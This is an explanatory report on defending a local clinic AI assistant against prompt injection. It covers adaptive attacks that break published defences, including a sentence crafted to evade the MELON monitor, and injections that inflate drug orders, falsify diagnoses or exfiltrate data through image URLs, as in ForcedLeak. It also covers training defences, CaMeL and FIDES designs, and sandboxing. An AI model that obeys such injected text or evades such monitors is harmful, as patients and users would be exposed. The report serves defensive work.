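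Two of the defences in the table, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully optimised safety prompt | 98% |
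| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate requests from data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer safe answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a model repeating a secret key | Evaded in every case |
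| MELON | Compares tool calls from two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The attack designed around how MELON worked added a sentence telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising a file. MELON's second run, in which the model summarises a file, then showed no sign of the attack.

The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to defeat 40 combinations of tasks, models and defences. They defeated all 40. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. The 100% counts a case as defeated if any participant succeeded, so one person working alone would do worse.

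The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests and attacks differed. The team also put no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Still, the results make it hard to trust low scores on static tests. Xiang and colleagues say that existing benchmarks for prompt injection in agents, including AgentDojo, contain only static attacks and can create a false sense of security.

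### Stronger training

Chen, Peng and colleagues published a successor to Meta-SecAlign in October 2026 that resists adaptive attacks much better. They found that the earlier training formula keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on the injected prompt, which is often to follow the injection. They replaced π₀(· | x), the original model's probability of giving an answer to the injected prompt, with its probability of giving the same answer when the prompt contains no injection. The rest of the formula is unchanged, but training now concentrates on the examples where the injection affected the original model most.

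They also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model wrote eight injections and another scored how well they worked on the model in training. The process then repeated from the best injection for 30 rounds. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters. The team then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6 27B.

In an adaptive test, the attacker had 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original Qwen3.6 27B, 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign training and 8.8% after the new training. The newly trained model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original.

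In one case from another test, the user asked the agent to diagnose a patient, and an injection told it to give a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The Meta-SecAlign model followed the injection, while the newer model gave the correct diagnosis. Across 481 cases where the injection resembled the user's task, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign model and 12.3% against the newer one.

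*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains the model using a score for each token of its answer. A model sometimes answers the user's question properly and then adds what the attacker asked for, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. To score the tokens, the original model is given the prompt without the injection. It gives high scores to tokens that belong to the user's task and low scores to those that are there only because of the injection.

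The team tested the resulting model on SEP against an attacker model that had learned to defeat it. The attacker got ten attempts per case and succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign and 61.2% for a method that scored whole answers. The defended model's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability stayed at 88.1%.

The team examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model had solved and the trained one had not. In 20 of them, the trained model had switched to an unrelated problem or given a corrupted final answer, a strange fault that the average did not show. The same fault could have serious consequences if it occurred while the model was calculating a drug order.

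The papers on Meta-SecAlign and its two successors share authors, so these results need independent confirmation. The papers also report different static attack success rates on SEP for Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6 27B: 6.4%, 2.9% and 28.9%. They used separately trained copies and did not all measure success the same way, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### Local and hosted models

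The table compares the newest results for a model that fits on a laptop with results for hosted models. DTaP is a collection of realistic agent tasks with strong prepared injections. Chen, Peng and colleagues used 1,838 of them.

| Model | Where it runs | Benchmark | Attempts per case | Adaptive? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, original | Laptop | AgentDojo | 800 | Yes | 81.3% |
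| Qwen3.6 27B, SecPO | Laptop | AgentDojo | 800 | Yes | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, SecOPD | Laptop | SEP | 10 | Yes | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, SecPO | Laptop | SEP | 10 | Yes | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, original | Laptop | DTaP | 1 | No | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, SecPO | Laptop | DTaP | 1 | No | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted by OpenAI | DTaP | 1 | No | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted by Anthropic | DTaP | 1 | No | 8.1% |
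| GPT-5 | Hosted by OpenAI | AgentDojo | 1 | No | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted by Google | AgentDojo | 1 | No | 2.3% |

Special training makes the laptop model much harder to attack. With it, the model does about as well on DTaP as Claude Opus 4.6 and better than GPT-5.5. The three ran in different harnesses, with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, so the gap may partly reflect the harness. Chen, Peng and colleagues also say their model matches GPT-5.5 in the adaptive test with 800 attempts. Neither hosted model is its company's newest, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best hosted models now do.

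Hosted models seem better at resisting injections that trigger tool calls than injections that change what they write. In static tests by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, attacks in the SEP benchmark succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, but 4.0% against a Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. AgentDojo scores, which measure resistance to injected tool calls, are therefore not enough on their own for a clinic worried about false summaries.

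### Attacks prepared on a downloaded copy

Chen, Peng and colleagues assume in their main tests that the attacker can't use the model's weights. The clinic can't assume this, even if it uses a specially trained version of its model, because the model's weights are public.

An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradient attacks. On the AlpacaFarm tests, prepared injections succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B 0.5% of the time, while a gradient attack succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch, and report that their training improves resistance to these attacks. But if the clinic's filter is also public, an attacker can download it and look for text that gets past both the filter and the model.

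Gradient attacks also take a lot of computing. A standard one runs the model 256,000 times to optimise 20 tokens. A search attack needs only the model's outputs, so a local copy may help an attacker mainly by letting them practise freely. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, they could make 800 on one computer in under seven hours. No provider would see these attempts, and any fix would first have to reach the disconnected clinic.

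One successful injection may also work on many laptops that run the same model and harness. The clinics' prompts differ because their stock lists and requests do, but the attacker can invent a hundred stock lists, test the injection with all of them and improve it until it works with most. The attacker may therefore know that the injection will probably succeed before the price list reaches a clinic.

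### Why a low success rate can mislead

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time sounds unlikely to do much harm. But if an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A supplier's catalogue can hold a hundred injections, and failed attempts do the attacker almost no harm unless somebody notices them.

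The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. The same text sent to the same model in the same circumstances will usually fail every time or succeed every time, so five clinics with identical assistants could all resist an injection or all follow it. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because p rises with every attempt. An attacker who has already practised on a copy of the assistant may need only one attempt at the clinic.

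A benchmark average can mislead in the other direction. If attacks always work on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at one of the safe tasks would all fail. The 8.8% in the adaptive AgentDojo test is 7 cases out of 80. If every attempt at every case had the same chance of success, that chance would be only about 1 in 8,700 per attempt. More likely, a few cases were fairly easy to attack and the others were very hard. The clinic would need to know which of its own tasks are easy to attack.

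### What imperfect defences are worth

People who build these defences can reasonably argue that the defences still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues, who broke many of them, agree that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the injections that Google found on public websites were unsophisticated. Peng and colleagues go further, arguing that their results challenge the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. But they expect future attacks to do better, and advise developers to also limit what the agent can do.

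Making an attack take more work helps most when each victim needs a separate attack. A small clinic is probably not worth a week of an expert's time. But if the same injection works on thousands of copies of a popular assistant, the attacker only has to do that work once.

The clinic should still use a model trained to resist injection if it does the work well enough, because the protection doesn't slow the laptop down. A small classifier is also worth adding if the staff can cope with the false alarms. But when the clinic decides what the assistant may do, it should assume that an injection will sometimes succeed.

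## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about actions

If an injection will sometimes deceive the model, the rest of the system has to limit what the attacker gains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. At the clinic, the assistant could then take prices from a price list, but nothing in the list could cause it to send a message.

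The principle works even if the model fails to recognise an attack, but it makes the agent less capable. The team thinks a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's language models, so they describe six patterns for agents with deliberately limited abilities.

### Six design patterns

The most restrictive pattern, the action selector, lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results. The assistant could turn "what are we short of?" into a command that opens the stock list on the nurse's screen. A hostile document can't affect the model because the model never reads documents. For the same reason, the assistant can't summarise a letter or use the result of one step to choose the next.

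A plan-then-execute agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted and then keeps to the list. If a nurse asks it to send today's appointments to the doctor, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the doctor. An injection in a calendar entry can't add another call, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which has no dangerous tools and may return only a very simple answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the assistant looks for recall notices among forty letters this way, a malicious letter can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't change how the assistant treats the other thirty-nine.

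Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. It pairs a planner model, which can call tools but never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $ADDRESS, and the planner uses the names without seeing the contents. When the planner calls the email tool with $ADDRESS, the code fills in the real value. Injected instructions can't reach the planner, but they can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

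In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models, and ordinary software runs it. A program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle more complicated tasks than a list of calls can. False values can still pass through the program.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request, such as text a nurse might paste in from a malicious web page. The agent converts the request into something like a database query, then deletes the request before writing an answer. In the team's example, a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. His message is deleted before the model writes the quote, although it could still have influenced the query.

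Builders can combine these patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern or code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant, which is the closest of their ten case studies to the clinic's assistant.

### The clinic's order as a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working code-then-execute system. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how CaMeL's parts fit together. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It calls the quarantined model like any other function and tags each value the model returns. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call.

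Suppose the nurse selects a letter from a supplier, Hill Medical, and asks the assistant to order what it says the clinic needs. The planner sees her request, the file name and the list of tools, but not the letter. It could write this:

```
letter = read_file("hill_medical_letter.pdf")
items = quarantined_model(
    "List each medicine the letter says we need, with the quantity.",
    letter,
    output=[{"medicine": str, "quantity": int}])
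for item in items:
    place_order(
        supplier="Hill Medical",
        medicine=item["medicine"],
        quantity=item["quantity"],
        address=clinic_address())
```

The assistant's builder has already written a policy for placing orders. It resembles a CaMeL policy that Xiang and colleagues give as an example, which allows a calendar event if all the attendees are trusted:

```
def place_order_policy(supplier, medicine, quantity, address):
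    if is_trusted(supplier) and is_trusted(address):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied()
```

The letter recommends 20 boxes of paracetamol and 10 insulin pens. But somebody has added hidden text telling the assistant to send the patient list to an outside address, deliver the order to another building and order 200 insulin pens. The program runs as follows:

1. The planner finishes the program before anything opens the letter, so the hidden text can't change it.
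2. The interpreter reads the letter and tags its contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the letter and tries to obey all the hidden text. It has no tools, so it can only produce an answer, and the interpreter accepts only a list of medicines and whole numbers.
4. The model returns 20 boxes of paracetamol and 200 insulin pens. The interpreter tags these values as untrusted too.
5. The interpreter checks each order against the policy. The supplier comes from the nurse's request and the address from the clinic's settings, so the policy allows both orders.

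The patient list is safe, but the clinic has ordered 190 too many insulin pens. The table shows what else an attacker could and couldn't do with this program.

| Attacker's aim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send out the patient list | Fails | The program never reads patient records or sends messages |
| Change the delivery address | Fails | The address comes from the clinic's settings |
| Order 200 pens instead of 10 | Succeeds | The policy doesn't restrict the quantity |
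| Order a different medicine | Succeeds | The name comes from the letter |
| Leave out the paracetamol | Succeeds | The interpreter can't tell that an item is missing |

The builder can limit the damage with ordinary checks. For example, the policy could accept only medicines in the clinic's catalogue and refuse any quantity more than twice the largest order of the past year. If the clinic has never ordered more than 15 insulin pens at once, the attacker can get at most 30 in one order.

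Xiang and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL's policy for sending money. The policy requires the recipient to come from the user, but it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile web page can raise the payment. The policy is also sometimes too strict, since it blocks payment of a genuine bill if the recipient's details appear only in the invoice.

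CaMeL's payment policy also requires that the recipient be allowed to see all the information in the call. A similar rule at the clinic would stop the program from putting patients' names in the comment field of an order.

A policy that checks one call at a time can miss a harmful series of calls. The hidden text could list insulin ten times, at 30 pens each, and every order would pass. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL can't express requirements about the order of events and doesn't verify a program before running it. It proposes adding both. A simpler fix for the clinic is to add up the quantities for each medicine before placing any orders.

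CaMeL assumes that the planner and the tools are trustworthy. The clinic should therefore run the planner on its own laptop, since a dishonest peer running it could write any program. The quarantined model could run on a neighbour's machine with less risk, because the design already accounts for false answers from it, but the neighbour could still read the documents.

### Labels that follow the data

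Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels the data that passes through it. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label:

trusted(x and y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

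readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. The table shows what happens if the assistant writes a message using both the patient list and a supplier's letter.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient list | Yes | Nurse, doctor |
| Supplier's letter | No | Nurse, doctor, supplier |
| Message based on both | No | Nurse, doctor |

FIDES has two main rules. It allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it depends on trusted data alone. It allows a tool to send data to people only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule stops the assistant from sending this message to the supplier, even if an injection has completely deceived the model.

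Under the first rule, an ordinary agent can't take any more consequential actions once its planner reads the letter, because the whole conversation becomes untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides the untrusted parts of each tool result behind variable names and shows the planner the rest. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or query the quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but this makes the conversation untrusted.

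Sometimes the planner needs only a small piece of information from the letter, such as whether it reports a shortage. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. An attacker can change the answer, but one yes or no can't carry an instruction. But the attacker's influence grows with the number of questions. Ten answers have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations, so a cautious policy would also limit how many answers the planner can use.

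Labels don't stop people from drawing conclusions from what the agent does. Costa and colleagues note that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer private information. If the clinic orders a medicine for a rare disease, the supplier can guess that a patient there has the disease, even though the order contains no patient data.

Labels must also stay attached to data when it passes between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents. Until the five clinics share such a system, each should treat the text of its neighbours' messages as untrusted, even when the signature is valid.

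### How well these designs do on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. To measure security, Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting and used an attack designed for an attacker who knows which tools the agent has.

With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and those still succeeded because FIDES sometimes read the hidden text anyway. Adding the policy checks reduced the number to zero.

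These figures are from a static attack, but cleverer wording wouldn't help an attacker much, because ordinary code makes the final decision. But the result depends on the labels being right. The team labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo had an attack that used it. A clinic doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear, so it would have to distrust everything from outside, which could block more genuine work.

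The count of zero also leaves out some attacks that would matter to the clinic. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against the full version of FIDES, but the team discounted them after checking them by hand. The kinds of attack it discounted included those that changed some text without changing what the agent did, which could include putting a false dose in a summary.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

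| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Enforcing security reduces task completion the most in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Without reading the untrusted transaction descriptions, the agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule and counted as a success. A policy check can't determine whether the planner had a good reason for an allowed action.

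*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on newer models. Across nine combinations of model and defence, attacks on AgentDojo tasks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. One type of attack succeeded 50.4% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they consider the usual comparison unfair because it requires the secure agent to finish without help, while the ordinary agent acts as if a person had approved everything it did. In practice, many products ask the user for approval before each consequential action.

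They therefore also counted approvals. Their ordinary agent requires approval before every consequential action, while FIDES requires it only when an action would break a rule. They also built PRUDENTIA, an agent on top of FIDES that gives the planner the rules and labels so that it can avoid breaking the rules. The last column of the table gives the total approvals for all the tasks the agent completed.

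| Model | Agent | Completed with approvals | Completed without any | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, the secure agents completed more tasks than the ordinary one, and PRUDENTIA needed about one seventh as many approvals. Needing fewer approvals would suit a clinic where the nurse is often busy with a patient. With GPT-4o, both secure agents completed fewer tasks than the ordinary one when approvals were available, so these designs seem to need a strong planner.

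PRUDENTIA saves some approvals by letting the user vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can mark it as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. But if the nurse vouches for a letter that hides an injection in white text on a white page, she also vouches for the injection, and the approval counts don't reflect that risk. The experiments assumed that people would catch every harmful action, so the result also depends on how clearly the screen shows what the nurse is approving.

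These designs also need more calls to the model. In tests with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES took 22 to 30% more turns than an ordinary agent with the same policy checks, and PRUDENTIA took roughly two to three times as many. Kolluri and colleagues say the number of turns is a good guide to the time taken and that they haven't tried to reduce it. A ten-minute task on the clinic's laptop might therefore take 20 to 30 minutes with PRUDENTIA. The laptop doesn't need more memory for weights, though, because one model can act as both the planner and the quarantined model.

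### When the next step depends on the document

A supplier's letter might say that insulin orders now need a separate form. The assistant can't know this until it reads the letter, so a plan based only on the nurse's request would use the old form. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way. Xiang and colleagues count only 6 that require a change of plan or policy, perhaps because a program with conditions can handle some of the others. They argue that the benchmark therefore makes fixed plans look more useful than they are.

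A March 2026 paper gives the example of an agent that requests sales figures from an online service and gets an error because the address has changed. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request indefinitely. A fixed plan is also a problem for an agent that repairs software, because what it needs to fix depends on which tests fail.

A planner could try to write a condition for everything that might happen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer, such plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. In 24 of those 40 branches, a model's output determined which path the program took. An attacker who can influence that output can choose between paths that the planner wrote, even without adding a new one. If the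 clinic's program reorders a medicine whenever a letter reports a shortage, a false report would trigger an order.

Xiang and colleagues would let the agent change its plan, but only under restrictions. They suggest several:

- A second model judges each proposed change from the kind of short, structured record described earlier.
- The agent's model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and ordinary code traces each one to its source. The system can then block instructions from outside documents or ask the user about them.
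- Before the agent reads a page, a model writes a small program to check what comes back. For a price list, the program might accept only digits from the price column and ignore everything else.

The team admits that this rules out a complete guarantee. They want attacks to succeed only with a lot of effort, much as a company expects a human assistant to avoid obvious frauds but not every fraud. The hardest cases are changes that look reasonable. If a letter directs the clinic to a new order form, the judge may see only that the supplier has a new form, which could be true. Calling the supplier on a known number would be a better check.

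There is little evidence yet about how well restricted replanning works. Xiang and colleagues' position paper reports no experiments. DRIFT, which also uses a model to decide whether to change the plan, did well in *AutoDojo*'s tests, but an attacker who adapts to DRIFT may still be able to mislead that model.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that an agent like CaMeL writes a new program in seconds and runs it without testing it. In their example, the user asks the agent to book the holiday rental that Bob recommended by email. The program searches for mail from Bob and books whatever it finds, but an attacker can also use the name Bob. The clinic's program would have the same flaw if it searched for a letter from Hill Medical instead of using the file the nurse selected.

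One proposal is that agents should mostly run workflows, which are programs prepared and tested for a particular kind of task. A team of AI agents, with help from human experts, would design each workflow, attack it to find weaknesses and release it gradually. Many users would share the workflow, spreading its cost. The agent on the user's machine would only have to pick the right workflow and fill in the details.

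More design time can also lead to a safer way of doing the task. For the holiday rental, the team imagines a button that appears beside an email when a model recognises a recommendation for a trusted booking site. Nothing happens until the user presses it, so a successful injection can at worst make a button appear in the wrong place. The clinic could have a similar button beside letters from known suppliers. Pressing it would open an order form with the quantities filled in.

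No measurements support this proposal either. It works only if AI agents can produce reliable workflows and enough people need the same ones. Geambasu and colleagues also acknowledge that tested workflows may fail in untested ways when chained together. If no workflow fits a request, the agent must refuse, wait for a new one or improvise, and improvising brings back the original risks. A disconnected clinic can't get a new workflow until its connection is restored.

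Prepared workflows still seem the better choice for the clinic, which does the same few jobs every month. It could download the workflows while it has a connection and ask the nurse to handle anything unusual, such as a new form. Restricted replanning makes more sense for open-ended work like repairing software, where nobody can prepare for every outcome.

### Can a small local model write the plan?

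A planner that writes a program has to get all of it right before seeing any results. Suppose each line has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the task. The 11-line program for the clinic's order would work about 90% of the time, a 52-line program 59% and a 213-line program 12%. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the calculation shows why long programs are hard for a model that makes even occasional mistakes.

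The FIDES results also suggest that the planner's ability matters a lot. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls that made the conversation untrusted. Reasoning would probably help a local planner too, but it can take many minutes on a laptop.

*CapLite* (2026) tests the idea by running CaMeL on AgentDojo with small language models. The same model serves as both planner and quarantined model, with reasoning turned off. The paper attributes 448 of the failures, or 42.8%, to planning in which the changes the agent committed to were wrong or missing. It also notes that a small formatting error can stop an agent from acting. One parser for tool calls removes the first and last characters of each call because it expects brackets there. Small models often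 leave the brackets out, so the agent runs no tool.

*CapLite*'s own design does not have the model write any of the security rules. That seems wise for the clinic too, because a planner's mistake in a security policy may let an attacker choose the delivery address, whereas a mistake in a program may mean the paracetamol isn't ordered.

The strongest laptop models may do better than these results suggest. Qwen3.6 27B completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's tasks in the tests described earlier. But it worked in an ordinary loop and could correct itself after each tool call, so that score doesn't show how often it would write a correct program in advance.

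Choosing a prepared workflow is much easier than writing a program. Geambasu and colleagues warn that even this could be hard with a large collection, because many workflows would overlap. A clinic with a dozen clearly different workflows would mostly avoid that problem. The assistant could show the nurse which workflow it has chosen before running it, and open the ordinary order form if none of them fits.

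## Limiting what a deceived agent can reach

If an injection deceives the clinic's model so completely that the attacker in effect chooses every tool call, the damage depends on the tools, the code that checks each call, the operating system, the network and the equipment. Each of these can block some actions whatever the model outputs. But none can block the actions that the assistant's job requires, so the attacker can still use those.

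### Narrow tools

A tool that runs any command lets the attacker do anything the nurse's account can do. A tool that only places orders, with fields for the supplier, medicine and quantity, can't delete patient records, but the attacker can still use it to order the wrong medicine.

Narrow tools also make each action easier to check. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security rules make little sense for an agent that operates a browser through clicks and keystrokes, because the click alone doesn't show what effect it will have. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, therefore checks the web requests the clicks produce. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that an important action should reach the checking code as a tool call with fixed fields, never as a sentence that only another model could interpret.

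The attacker must not be able to change the tools themselves. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that in many agents a malicious extension can replace a trusted tool. They recommend a fixed list of tools that nothing can alter while the agent runs.

### A check on every call

A policy engine is ordinary code that allows each tool call, refuses it, or refers it to the user. CaMeL's policies depend on where each value came from, but simpler rules are useful too. In O'Reilly's example, a deceived purchasing agent tries to approve an invoice for $1.2 million. The code requires a person's approval for invoices above $10,000 and rejects any above $50,000, so the call never reaches the payment system.

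The attacker can still do anything within the limits, such as approving many invoices for $9,000 each. A limit on the number or total value of invoices would reduce the loss.

O'Reilly also recommends comparing the amount with the company's own records rather than with claims in an email. For the clinic, this works only if the assistant can't edit the stock list. Otherwise, an attacker could have it lower the insulin count and then place an order that looks reasonable.

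Good rules are hard to write because an agent's task changes with every request. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. In Christodorescu and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to comment on a problem report, which requires permission to write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the report, which requires only permission to read it. By then the agent may have read untrusted text, so letting the model work out the new permissions is risky. Clearing its context first would be safer but would lose the earlier conversation. The clinic can mostly avoid this problem by attaching a fixed set of permissions to each prepared workflow.

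### Passwords in a separate process

If the assistant can read the password for a supplier's ordering system, an attacker can steal it and log in from another computer, where none of the clinic's checks apply. To prevent this, a separate process can hold the password and add it to a request only after the policy engine has allowed the call.

The attacker can still misuse the account through that process while the injection controls the assistant. But they can't take the password, so their access ends when staff remove the injection.

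### The sandbox

A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. It matters most when an agent writes and runs its own code, because a rule that permits running code doesn't control what the code does.

The clinic could put the assistant in a sandbox with the price lists and the stock list, and keep the accounts and the backups outside, where a deceived assistant couldn't reach them. But if its work requires patient records, those have to be inside the sandbox, where an attacker can read, change or delete them. Staff could restore deleted records from the backups, but they couldn't make leaked records private again.

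Isolation has also failed in practice because people configured it wrongly.

### Permitted addresses

The laptop can block all network connections except those on an approved list. A deceived assistant then can't send the patient list directly to an attacker's server, but it can still misuse any address the clinic has to allow. If the clinic allows a mail service, the assistant can write to anyone through it unless another rule limits the recipients. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same restrictions to web browsing, email, chat and commands, since an attacker will use whichever route is left open.

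A list of addresses can also become unsafe without anybody editing it. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agents, mentioned earlier, the permitted domain had expired. Noma Labs, the security company that discovered the flaw, rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity in a report that Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker filled in a public form for potential customers and put an injection in the description field. Salesforce stored the text with its other customer data.
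2. Later, an employee asked the agent about that entry. The injection told the agent to look up customers' email addresses and end its answer with an image whose web address contained them.
3. To display the image, the employee's browser requested that address and so sent the data to the server there.

Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, which should have stopped the third step. But one approved domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, "had expired and become available for purchase", according to Noma, as quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben. The researchers bought it and demonstrated the leak.

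According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the problem on 28 July 2025 and deployed a fix on 8 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and now prevents its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. This fixes the vulnerability, but somebody still has to keep the list up to date.

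The clinic could encrypt its orders with a key the supplier had handed over in person. Anyone who later bought the supplier's old domain would then receive messages they couldn't read.

### Limits on equipment

Most vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8°C. If the assistant can adjust the vaccine fridge, the fridge's own controller should refuse any setting outside a safe range. The controller would then protect the vaccines even if an attacker had taken over the laptop completely, when a limit in the laptop's software might no longer work.

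The attacker could still choose the warmest permitted setting or change the temperature every few minutes. A minimum time between changes would prevent the second. The attacker might also make the assistant report a normal temperature when the fridge had failed, so the clinic needs a separate thermometer with an alarm that the assistant can't turn off.

### Buterin's messaging service

Buterin combines several of these controls in a system he built for himself, described in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He runs most of his models in a sandbox made with a Linux program called bubblewrap. Programs in the sandbox can see only one folder and any other files he has listed. He also chooses which ports (numbered connection points on the computer) they can use.

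Outside the sandbox, a small service collects Buterin's email and his messages from the chat app Signal. The agent can read all of them and can message him without asking, but the service sends a message to anyone else only after he confirms it. In his notes on the program, published as *messaging-daemon*, he writes that the agent should have access to port 6000, where it makes requests, but not to port 7000, where a person approves them.

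At the clinic, the assistant might read the week's messages through port 6000 and send the nurse a summary. The service would deliver the summary immediately because the nurse owns the account.

Suppose one of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the patient list to a stranger. The assistant asks the service to send the list, but the service holds the outgoing message and shows it to the nurse. If the assistant also follows an injected instruction to approve the outgoing message, the sandbox blocks its connection to port 7000. The list stays on the laptop unless the nurse approves the message, which she might do if the request looks routine.

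When Buterin asked his agent to send what looked like a scam email, the model refused the first time. The second time, it prepared the message but advised him to reconsider. He doesn't rely on the model's caution, because future attacks could be more sophisticated. He wants risky actions to require approval from both a person and a model, hoping the two will make different mistakes.

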